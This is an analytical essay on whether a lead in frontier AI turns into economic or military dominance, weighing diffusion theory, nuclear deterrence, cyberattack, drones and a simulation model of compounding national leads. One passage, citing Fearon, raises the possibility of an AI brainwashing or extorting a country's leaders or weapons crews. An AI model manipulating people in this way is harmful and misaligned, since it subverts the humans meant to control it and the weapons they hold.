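If AI does remove the shortage of skills, how much a country gains from it will still depend on diffusion, but the speed of diffusion will depend mainly on computing power. A country with twice as many spare chips as its rival, and software that is twice as efficient, could put four times as many AI engineers to work. The number of universities, which Ding counts, would then matter less than the number of data centres.

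In Ding's cases, a country could lead in invention and trail in adoption because different people did the two jobs. If an AI could do both, the leading developers would supply better engineers as well as better software, and the country with the best model might also be the fastest adopter. The German and Japanese examples would then be much weaker evidence against the importance of being first.

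The country with the best AI might still not spread it through its economy much faster than others. Adapting AI to a bakery or a warehouse may not require the best model in the world, and open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones. If AI shortened the wait from forty years to four, a country that started six months late would miss an eighth of the process, probably the least productive part. The scarce resource might also be something other than chips. China leads in industrial robots and its electricity supply is growing fast, so it could automate its factories faster than the United States even if it automates its offices more slowly.

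## Whether a frontier lead becomes military power without wide adoption

A country that was slow to adopt AI in its warehouses and hospitals could still win the contest the race argument describes if a small group with a superintelligence could disarm the country's rival first. Ding's book is about productivity and barely discusses this possibility. But he and Allan Dafoe, then his colleague at Oxford, had already studied how general-purpose technologies change armed forces.

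### How electricity changed armies and navies

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, expect a general-purpose technology to affect armed forces through many applications instead of one new weapon, and indirectly by making arms factories more productive. They expect these effects to take decades. Under their "industrial dependency hypothesis", armed forces gain most when they can draw on a civilian economy already strong in the technology. Civilian firms have far more uses for electricity, for example, than an army does, so most electrical engineers and suppliers work for them.

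Researchers have tested this question on the military use of electricity. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet carried wireless telegraphs by 1900, and navies first used them in war in 1904. Air forces took much longer, and Germany did not equip its whole air force with radio until 1938. Hertz also discovered the reflections that radar relies on, but radar had its main effect in the Second World War. Some of the delay was organisational. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

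Russia shows why a few good inventions were not enough for military power. Its forces jammed Japanese radio in 1904, the first use of electronic warfare, and Japan had once sent a delegation to learn about Russian electric mines. But at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans obtained Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners. The Russian military had sponsored research, trained scientists and tried to create a domestic electrical industry, yet the country still imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and the war cut off the supply.

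Russia was generally poorer than Britain, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, a narrower technology, and find that Russia came much closer to matching Britain there. The comparison is only a rough control because Russian submarines relied on German engines, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one technology in two countries is limited evidence. Evidence from a longer period supports the link between industry and military power. According to CNAS (2021), Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing in 1790. By 1900 Europe had 62% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. An industrial lead can therefore end in domination, though in this case it took more than a century.

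Two details in *Engines of Power* support the view that a frontier lead can become military power without wide adoption. One is that the first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them. A narrow weapon can therefore matter within about a decade even if a general-purpose technology takes several decades, and a superintelligence would presumably invent narrow weapons. The other is that British codebreakers read German diplomatic messages during the First World War and found the Zimmermann telegram, which helped bring the United States into the war. This was almost entirely intellectual work by a small group, but its military value came from the American army and industry that then joined the fight.

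If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects will come around the 2050s. That estimate is about the use of AI throughout an army, so it is not evidence about how soon a single AI-designed weapon could matter.

### Cost, organisation and copying

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises the book of the same name by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Horowitz argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains or operates. Even a state with enough money may fail to reorganise. States that can't afford the innovation may look for allies instead.

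The same requirements apply to the country that invents the weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War but Germany adopted more systematically in the Second. A superintelligence could write a new doctrine overnight, but officers would still have to accept it and units would have to practise it. Horowitz's theory suggests that militaries would adopt a new weapon fastest if their existing forces could use it without much change.

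Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, also considers whether AI would help the leader at all. He concentrates on narrow AI, which he compares to electricity and the combustion engine. In one of his scenarios, military algorithms stay close to commercial ones, so they spread quickly and shrink the gaps between countries, including the United States and China. But he allows that the most important military uses might have no civilian equivalent, or that computing power might be too expensive for most countries.

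Ding and Dafoe disagree with the first scenario because buying a dynamo is not enough to electrify an army. They expect the gap to last wherever one side has the stronger industrial base. Much of this disagreement comes from the two meanings of diffusion, since Horowitz mainly describes how fast rivals get the algorithms, while Ding and Dafoe describe how well armies use them. Either process would make it harder for a small group to turn a short lead in AI models into military dominance, though neither theory was developed to account for an AI that designs new weapons itself.

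### Nuclear retaliation

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals in most conflicts but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. A strategic monopoly would remove those deterrents too. Only a strategic monopoly clearly amounts to the lasting domination predicted in the race argument.

A nuclear deterrent depends on second-strike capability, which means having enough weapons survive a surprise attack to destroy some of the attacker's cities. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to end the attacker's vulnerability to this retaliation. He writes that the stronger side usually won wars between great powers before nuclear weapons, but that such a war is now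 more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

This argument is also a problem for diffusion theory. A country whose economy grew enormously because it adopted AI better than anyone else still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Ding does not claim it could, but he expects economic leadership to turn into military power eventually.

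Defenders of the race argument therefore need to explain how the leader could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons or dominate without confronting them. The table separates work an AI could do on its own computers from work in the physical world.

| Proposed shortcut | Mostly cognitive work | Factories, tests or trained forces |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling nuclear forces | Combining sensor data, predicting movements, planning the attack | Sensors and weapons in large numbers, a simultaneous strike, crews to carry it out |
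| Missile defence | Designing interceptors, telling warheads from decoys | Mass production, full-scale testing, continuous operation |
| Cyberattack | Finding flaws, writing software to exploit them | Reaching isolated systems, forces to follow up before the victim recovers |
| Drones | Design, navigation, coordination | Components, assembly lines, transport, trained units |
| Unknown weapons | Discovering the principle, designing the device | Unknown, but probably at least a prototype and a test |

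### Finding and destroying an arsenal

Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence could use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. The research institute LawAI notes that the first country to do this would soon be the only nuclear power, but is unsure whether arsenals would be that vulnerable.

AI could help most with the search for mobile launchers and submarines. It could combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals far faster than human analysts can. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that an attacker who locates a mobile launcher still has to pass the location to a weapon, and the launcher may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. Underwater vehicles have little room for batteries, and the physics of underwater communication makes it hard to report a submarine's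 position in real time. Watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take a very large number of sensors, with better batteries and smaller electronics than exist now. Horowitz is writing about particular uses of AI, not superintelligence. A superintelligence might well design those parts, but somebody would still have to manufacture them and put them in the sea.

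An attacker also has to succeed almost everywhere at once. Suppose a rival keeps 300 warheads in separate places and each attack has an independent 99% chance of success. On average three warheads would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be only 5%. To raise that chance to 99%, the attacker would have to fail no more than about once in every 30,000 attempts. No country could confirm such a figure by testing, because the real operation would happen once, against an enemy that was trying to hide. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate an attack's chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps have to work together. A president who ordered the attack would therefore have to risk several cities on an unverified estimate.

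The defender has cheaper options that don't require a superintelligence. It can build decoys, move its launchers unpredictably, keep bombers in the air and isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Fearon reports a suggestion that a country worried about its submarines could put them in a large inland lake, beyond the reach of enemy navies.

He concedes that AI could reduce the damage an attacker should expect from retaliation, at least until the defender adapts. How quickly the defender adapts depends on its politics and organisation. A leader in a fast intelligence explosion might finish a tracking network before its rival knew one was possible, though it would have to build the network in secret. The people best placed to judge this tend to know only one of the two fields involved. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI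 experts are not experts on nuclear deterrence, and that nuclear experts don't necessarily follow the latest AI.

### Missile defence

A leader with a perfect missile defence would not need to find its rival's weapons. An AI could design better interceptors and sort warheads from decoys, but the country would still need an enormous number of interceptors and sensors. Hendrycks and colleagues take the danger of a strategic monopoly very seriously, but they concede that even if superintelligence supplied the technical plan for such a defence, the speed of construction might depend on the country's "preexisting industrial capacity". They also note that the American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s cost a great deal and never produced an impermeable shield.

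This concession makes Ding's evidence relevant again. A country with a large, highly automated manufacturing sector could build the shield faster than one with better AI but fewer factories. A rival could also see the construction and would have time to respond or to carry out the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

Fearon thinks missile defence is even harder than a disarming strike. Missiles that change course unpredictably are difficult to intercept, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. A rival can also switch to weapons that don't fly through the defended space. Russia seems to have begun developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone partly because it was worried about American missile defence.

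### Cyberattack and the flood of software flaws

Cyberattack is the most promising way to turn a frontier lead into military power without wide adoption, because nearly all of the work is cognitive. An AI can find a software flaw, write a program that exploits it and make a thousand copies without any new factories. If one government's AI were much better at this than anyone else's, that government could use it long before AI had changed the rest of the economy.

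AI has already changed the first step, finding flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) put the year's total above 100,000 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so finding flaws is evidently not the main limit on attacks. An attacker also needs a target that runs the faulty software, a way to reach it and a reason to attack it. But because the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too, to about 1,400.

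Fixing flaws can be slower still. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to software maintainers. Only about 4% had a recorded fix, though some of the reports may have been too recent to have one. A rich company can do much better. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

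Power grids and water systems are in a worse position than Microsoft. The software that runs them can stay unpatched for years or even decades, Hendrycks and colleagues note, because operators can't interrupt the service or the developer has gone out of business. A country with a large lead in AI might therefore accumulate usable weaknesses faster than its rival could remove them. The public figures can't show how many weaknesses that country would have found, because they count disclosed flaws, and a government planning an attack would keep its discoveries secret.

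Damaging a power grid falls far short of disarming a nuclear state. As Ding noted, the state's most important systems are isolated from outside networks, and Fearon expects that isolation to get stricter as the threat grows. Disabling a command network would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need missiles, troops and good timing to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

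A temporary effect might be enough in a conventional war. Fearon acknowledges that if only one side's AI could remove every intruder from its own systems while disabling the enemy's command network, that side's forces would gain greatly, at least for a while, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides have good AI, he expects cyberattacks to discourage war slightly, because neither side could trust its own equipment to work when needed.

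### Drones

Drones depend heavily on software, and AI could quickly improve their navigation and targeting. But Fearon writes that an idea for a better swarm still has to go through factories, production processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions" before an army can use it. Training and exercises then require thousands more decisions.

The quantities in Aschenbrenner's proposal make manufacturing especially important. To make a billion drones in a year, a country would need a thousand factories that each made a million, and it would first have to build those factories and find the components. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that many countries depend on Chinese manufacturers for key drone parts, so an American lead in AI might not produce an American lead in drones.

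Robots could build the factories only after AI had spread through much of the physical economy, so the leader's military advantage would still depend on wide adoption.

Fearon credits early adoption of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russia. He guesses that better targeting will mostly favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground, and he doesn't expect it to let anyone conquer a nuclear power.

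### Weapons nobody has thought of

Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" in their list of possible superweapons. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" able to overwhelm any enemy system. Nobody can disprove these possibilities, but Fearon complains that policy becomes impossible to discuss if people may assume any capability that physics allows, because someone can always imagine one that defeats a given defence.

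Electricity once inspired similar predictions. In 1911 a magazine called *Technical World* predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would consume everything in their path across hundreds of miles. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. These weapons never appeared, and electricity did more for communications than for destruction. But experts also missed real developments. Bradley Fiske, an American officer who championed naval electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", as Ding and Dafoe recount. When the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt about death rays in the 1930s, he replied that using radio for detection was more promising. This history is a reason to distrust any particular forecast, including one that nothing decisive will turn up.

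Fearon's defences are weakest against manipulation. He is "not sure what could be done" if an AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders or the people who control its weapons. Such an attack would need no factories and would get past isolated networks. Fearon treats it as far-fetched and gives little evidence either way. The attack would also have to work on nearly everyone who could order or carry out a retaliation.

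### The American atomic monopoly

The atomic bomb was a real wonder weapon, and at first only the United States had it. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later the United States had a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost at 0.4% of US GDP. Most of the money went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium rather than to the scientists who designed the bomb.

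Until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the United States could act much more freely than a leader in AI could against a rival with hundreds of warheads. It still gained no lasting dominance. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air and did not use the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, but the US government did not adopt the idea.

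Defenders of the race argument can reasonably reply that the weapons were few and could not improve themselves. According to declassified records, the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The bombs were stored in pieces, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. A threat to destroy the Soviet Union with this force would not have been very convincing, especially since the Soviet army might have occupied much of Western Europe in response.

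But the small number of bombs supports Ding's side more than theirs. The United States knew more than any other country about making atomic bombs, yet for years its plants could produce only a handful. A superintelligence that designed a new physical weapon would face a similar limit unless it could also speed up production.

The argument about self-improvement is stronger. Unlike an atomic bomb, a superintelligence might design both its own successor and a stream of new weapons. If research ran ten times faster, a four-year monopoly would produce forty years' worth of ordinary progress. It would be as if the United States had held the weapon designs of 1985 while the Soviet Union was still working on its first bomb. How far the leader could turn those designs into military power would depend on the kind of weapon. It could make as many copies of a software weapon as it liked within hours.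 To make a physical weapon, it would need specialized factories, as the United States needed plutonium plants, and its stockpile after the first year might be about as small as the nine bombs of 1946.

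## A model of when a lead fades and when it grows

A leader that has to build factories before it can use its AI's designs needs its lead to last for years. A lead ends sooner if the rival copies the leader, and lasts longer if the leader has an advantage that compounds. In February 2026, Sytsma published a mathematical model of both effects. Depending on the model's parameters, a lead either fades, as leads did in Ding's cases, or grows until the rival can no longer catch up.

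The second outcome is Sytsma's decisive economic advantage. It depends on whether a lead is growing or shrinking, not on its size. A country 20% richer than its rival may have one, while a country three times as rich does not if the gap is closing.

### Three gaps and how they change

Sytsma compares a leader with a follower in three respects. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how much a unit of labour, human or artificial, can produce. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much AI labour the two economies use, which is close to what Ding means by diffusion. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in the chips, data centres and electricity available to run that AI.

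All three are natural logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means that the two are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. They change as follows:

rate of change of Δx = φ + λxΔx + βΔz

rate of change of Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)

rate of change of Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The term with τ applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. It stands for a shortage of chips or power, which slows deployment. During such a shortage, the technology equation uses Δh in place of Δz, because a country learns only from the AI it can actually run. Δy is the income gap. (The letters λ and β have different meanings here from those in the growth equation for software.)

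| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Share of the technology gap that closes each year (if negative) or that the gap adds to itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the leader's technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the leader's use | 0 to 1 |
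| μ | How much higher income adds to the leader's hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The remaining terms, φ, ξ and ψ, give the leader a head start in technology, deployment and hardware. These terms last for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade. If φ is 0.5, for example, the leader's technology is about 65% better than the follower's after a year, not counting any feedback.

How soon the income gap reaches its full size depends on how quickly investors respond. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's and its deployment is one and a half times as great. If investment adjusts at once, the leader is three times as rich as the follower. If investment adjusts slowly, the leader is about 2.2 times as rich at first, and reaches three times once its stock of buildings and machines has caught up. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment doesn't affect whether the technology gap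 grows.

### The simplest test

Once the head starts have faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, only two equations matter for technology and deployment:

rate of change of Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

rate of change of Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

In the long run both gaps change at the same percentage rate, r. The left-hand sides are then rΔx and rΔz, so (r − λx)Δx = βΔz and (r − λz)Δz = ρΔx. Multiplying these two equations together and cancelling the gaps gives

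(r − λx)(r − λz) = βρ

This is a quadratic equation in r. Its two solutions add up to λx + λz, and their product is λxλz − βρ. The gaps close only if both solutions are negative, which requires a negative sum and a positive product:

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

The second condition compares how fast the two leads wear off with how strongly they reinforce each other. Better technology increases use (ρ), and wider use improves technology (β). If this reinforcement is stronger than the wearing off, the lead grows.

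Suppose λx is −0.14, so the technology gap would halve in about five years on its own, and λz is −0.2. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the lead fades, because βρ is 0.01 and λxλz is 0.028. In the long run it shrinks at just under 7% a year, more slowly than either gap would alone, because each lead adds to the other.

If β and ρ are both 0.2 instead, βρ is 0.04, which is more than 0.028, and the lead grows. But it grows at only 3.2% a year and takes about 21 and a half years to double. The lead is a logarithm, so a leader 1.5 times as rich as its rival would become 2.25 times as rich in that time. A leader twice as rich would need nearly sixty years to become a hundred times as rich. A rival with sixty years to respond would not be in a hopeless position, so failing this test does not by itself make an advantage decisive in practice, because the speed at which the lead grows also matters.

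The test is much stricter if λx is positive, meaning that a lead in AI technology makes the next improvement come faster for the leader than for the follower. Because λz is always negative in the simulations, λxλz is then negative, and the lead grows whatever the values of β and ρ. The same is true when hardware is scarce.

### Learning from use

Sytsma calls the loop between β and ρ the "development flywheel". A country that uses more AI collects more data about what works, uses that data to train better models, and then finds more uses for them. This can make a lead grow even if AI never does its own research and the rival steadily copies the technology.

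Companies already run such loops. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes one for chatbots, in which developers train each new version of a model on the most useful of the millions of conversations users had with the previous version. This shows that β can be above zero for at least one product, which the developers were trying to make more engaging. It doesn't show how much a whole country's technology improves through use, and Sytsma found no data for estimating that.

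Economists who study this kind of learning doubt that it usually locks in a leader. Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that the advantage from user data is usually weaker than an ordinary network effect, such as people staying on a telephone system because everybody else uses it. According to *Is knowledge power?*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, a newcomer can compete with a modest number of users if most of the benefit comes from the first data collected. The leader also gets no lasting advantage from data that goes out of date quickly. Data about rare situations is an exception. A driverless-car company might need billions of miles of driving to encounter all the unusual hazards, and what it learned from each would stay useful for years.

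β would often start high and then fall as the leader learned most of what there was to learn, though Sytsma keeps it constant. If Reed is right that AI can master most jobs only through real use, β might stay high for longer, but much of the benefit would go to the country whose companies had the most foreign customers.

### Turning income into hardware

A shortage of hardware can stop the flywheel. Take the example in which β and ρ are 0.2 and the lead grows, and suppose the leader runs short of chips. Its effective deployment is then whatever its hardware allows, so ρ drops out. The lead now grows only if the leader turns its higher income into hardware fast enough. The same algebra as before gives the condition for a growing lead:

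βμ > λx(λh + μ)

If the hardware gap closes by 20% a year (λh = −0.2) and μ is 0.05, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.021, so the lead that was growing now fades by about 4.5% a year. If μ is 0.1, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.014, so the lead grows again. The lead switches from fading to growing when μ is about 0.082.

Sytsma calls this second loop a hardware moat. The richer country builds more data centres, uses more AI, learns more from using it and gets richer still. A chip shortage slows both countries, but it hurts the poorer one more because it can't afford to build enough to overcome the shortage.

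The range for μ corresponds roughly to investing between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year in AI infrastructure. Sytsma compares the top of the range to a wartime mobilisation. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, about double its average from 2009 to 2024. Some of that spending has nothing to do with AI, but even if all of it counted, μ would be about 0.025, and β would have to be about 0.98, at the top of its range, for the lead in this example to grow. GDP shares convert only loosely into μ, and the lead could grow with much less investment if rivals copied the technology more slowly. Still, the reinvestment loop seems to require either far more spending than the United States had reached in 2026 or an unusually strong effect of use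 on technology.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from the ranges, each run covering 20 years. Sytsma counted a hundredfold income gap as extreme dominance. To open that gap from equality in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

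About 21% of the runs had settings that bring the two sides back towards equality. In 51%, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the other side. In the other 28%, the lead grew so slowly that the leader ended only about 30% richer on average.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, 46% of runs reached a hundredfold gap with a three-month head start, and 62% did with a two-year one. But the share of runs heading back to equality stayed near 20% regardless of the head start's length. Whether a lead eventually fades or grows depends on the feedback, and a longer head start only affects how large the gap becomes.

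Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. The reinvestment loop accounted for 80 of the rest, and the flywheel alone for only two. Runs that began with a flywheel usually ran short of hardware as deployment grew, and then kept diverging only if the leader was investing heavily. Sytsma built a separate scenario to show that a flywheel could start the divergence without self-improving AI. In that scenario, AI is no more productive than a human worker and all three gaps close by 20% a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9.

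Runs with a positive λx took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the fastest took about three. Runs without a positive λx took a median of 14.5 years, according to Sytsma. These times don't support the idea that a lead of months decides the race economically. A superweapon might decide it sooner, but the model doesn't include weapons.

### How well late intervention works

Sytsma then tested two policies that the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. The first, "full-stack denial", targets the leader's research and its ability to expand, for example by restricting its access to advanced chips and the supplies for building data centres. The second, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI, through measures such as technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table gives the share of hundredfold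 gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

| Policy | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |

When medium denial did not prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of about 11 months if progress was self-reinforcing and nearly five years if it was not.

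In the worked example, medium denial cuts β by a fifth and subtracts 0.04 from λx, among other changes. With β and ρ both starting at 0.2, βρ falls from 0.04 to 0.032, while λxλz rises from 0.028 to 0.036. Because λxλz now exceeds βρ, the lead starts to fade. If λx had started at +0.14, it would still be +0.10 after the policy, and the lead would keep growing.

A cut of 0.04 can make λx negative only if it was already below 0.04, and Sytsma allows it to be as high as 0.5. The simulated policies therefore do poorly against self-reinforcing progress partly because they are so mild. These results don't show what would happen if a rival sabotaged the leader's training runs, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, or if both governments agreed to stop. The results without self-reinforcing progress come from only about 80 runs, so they are less precise than their decimal places make them look.

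Sytsma concludes that acting early generally matters more than acting forcefully. In simulations where progress was self-reinforcing, strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower acted early, but only 11.5% if it waited until the gap was fivefold. There are exceptions: without self-reinforcing progress, strong denial worked about equally well at a range of early starting points.

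Acting early helps because the leader is further from the hundredfold mark. Once the head starts have faded, a gap twice as large grows or shrinks by twice as much, so a policy that would eventually reverse a small lead would eventually reverse a large one too. The model therefore has no point of no return, though the real world may have one, for instance if a rich leader can buy up the world's supply of chips.

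### Why the shares are not probabilities

Extreme economic dominance occurs in 51% of the simulations, but Sytsma warns against treating the results as forecasts, and the choice of ranges shows why. The simulations draw λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5% of draws (0.50/0.80). A positive value assumes that a lead in AI technology reinforces itself, and the lead grows in all of those draws. Much of the disagreement between Ding and the forecasters is about whether a lead reinforces itself at all.

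Readers can partly undo this choice by reweighting the results with their own estimate of how likely self-reinforcement is. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5%) did.

| Chance that a lead in AI technology reinforces itself | Share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
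| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's ranges) | 51% |

The results in the right-hand column still depend on Sytsma's other ranges, so they aren't probabilities either. But they show that the headline result mostly reflects one assumption. Someone who gives self-reinforcement a one-in-ten chance should expect a hundredfold gap in about an eighth of such contests.

The upper limit of 0.5 is also weakly supported. To get it, Sytsma starts from the recent pace of software progress, which is a doubling every six months, or about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automated research is assumed to make this four times as fast, in line with Eth and Davidson's scenarios, which adds three times 1.4. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress counts towards technology in general, and that rivals fail to copy a quarter of the speed-up:

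0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Some evidence supports the half, but none supports the quarter. If rivals copied all but a tenth, the limit would be 0.21, and about 41% of draws would be positive instead of 62.5%.

This calculation also doesn't match how the model uses λx. It estimates how much faster the leader's technology improves than the follower's, which is a fixed amount to add to Δx each year. The model instead multiplies Δx by λx, so the leader's advantage in speed grows as it pulls ahead. The two agree only when Δx is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At larger gaps, the model makes the leader accelerate much more than the evidence for λx implies, and this affects the fastest runs most.

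A positive λx is also different from an intelligence explosion, although Sytsma calls it one. It describes the gap between two countries, so it combines the leader's self-improvement with the follower's copying. If both countries' AI improved itself and each quickly learned from the other, there could be an explosion while λx stayed negative. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives an example of how this might happen. Three organisations each have too little feedback to sustain accelerating progress alone, but they can sustain it together because each one's improvements help the others. The paper's numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible, given how much AI labs learn from each other's papers and products.

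### Constant rates and catching up

Sytsma holds λx constant for 20 years. At 0.5, the technology gap, measured in logarithms, would double about every 17 months and end up about 22,000 times its initial size, which is physically impossible. Reaching the hundredfold mark in the runs doesn't require 20 years of feedback, but it does require about a decade on average.

It might not. In Burtsev's model, AI progress speeds itself up only while the feedback is stronger than the growing difficulty of research, which is much the same balance that Eth and Davidson's r measures. But Burtsev lets the balance change as researchers use up what a given approach to AI can offer. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, AGI leads to superintelligence in less than half a year, and then the acceleration ends. A new scientific idea could restart it. Until then, the follower could close the gap, as in the earlier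 example of two labs with a common ceiling.

The follower's ability to catch up is constant as well. When λx is −0.14, copying closes 14% of the technology gap each year, whether the leader is slightly ahead or fifty times ahead. In practice, a country far behind would have more to copy and a stronger reason to spend money on copying. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer contests would diverge, and those that did would end in a very large but finite gap. But a country far enough behind might lack the hardware or the skilled people to use what it copied.

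A third possibility is that the lead stops changing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances at speed a through its own research and closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month by copying. If the leader advances at speed ν, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ. For example, if the leader gains 3 points a month, and the follower gains 1 point by itself and closes 10% of the gap by copying, the gap settles at 20 points and stays there as long as those rates hold.

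Sytsma's equations allow the same thing if the head start never ends. With λx at −0.14, no effect from deployment and a permanent φ of 0.1, Δx settles at about 0.71, so the leader's technology stays roughly twice as good as the rival's. This doesn't happen in the simulations because every head start in them begins to fade within two years. Yet a steady lead that a rival could still overturn by improving may best describe what Ding means by economic leadership.

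### AI as a perfect substitute for people

In Sytsma's model, AGI can replace human labour in any productive task, so the billionth AI worker is as useful as the first. Each AI worker is between 1 and 16 times as productive as a person. The upper figure is based on AI working all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, and being four times as efficient per hour.

This is a reasonable way to study AGI, though legal, physical and political obstacles could slow its adoption. Sytsma includes a deployment gap but assumes that countries can use AI reliably and keep it under control.

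An appendix relaxes the assumption of perfect substitution. While people still do an important part of the work, adding more AI raises output by less, and any loop that passes through deployment gets weaker. In the worked example, halving βρ from 0.04 to 0.02 would bring it below 0.028, and the lead would fade instead of growing. The loops might therefore be weak early in adoption and get stronger as AI took over more of the work. A country that led early could lose its lead before the loops became strong enough to preserve it.

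### A better model against wider use

In every simulation, the leader starts level with or ahead of the follower in technology, deployment and hardware. The simulations therefore leave out the case that Ding and the race's supporters disagree about most, in which one country has better AI and the other uses AI more widely.

The equations can still describe that contest. In the example where λx is −0.14 and β and ρ are 0.2, and both sides have enough hardware, the sign of Δx + 0.86Δz determines which country eventually pulls ahead. A lead in deployment is worth 0.86 times as much as an equal lead in technology, which follows from the same algebra as the test. Even if one country's technology is 65% better (Δx = 0.5), the other will overtake it if its people and AI together provide more than about 1.8 times as much effective labour per person.

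If a technological lead reinforces itself, with λx at +0.14 and everything else the same, the number falls to 0.46. The country with wider use would then need about 2.9 times as much effective labour to make up for the same technological disadvantage. Self-reinforcing progress makes the frontier more important, as the race's supporters say, but a big enough lead in adoption can still outweigh a technological lead.

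Ding's supporters can cite this result and the reinvestment loop. Sytsma writes that for a leader, "Winning the deployment and infrastructure races may suffice", and notes that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure at scale could give it an advantage without the best models. But in Ding's theory, one country can overtake another as economic leader. If the loops are strong enough, the country that adopts best keeps getting richer relative to its rivals and none overtakes it. Adoption would then be the way to win the kind of contest that Ding doubts is taking place.

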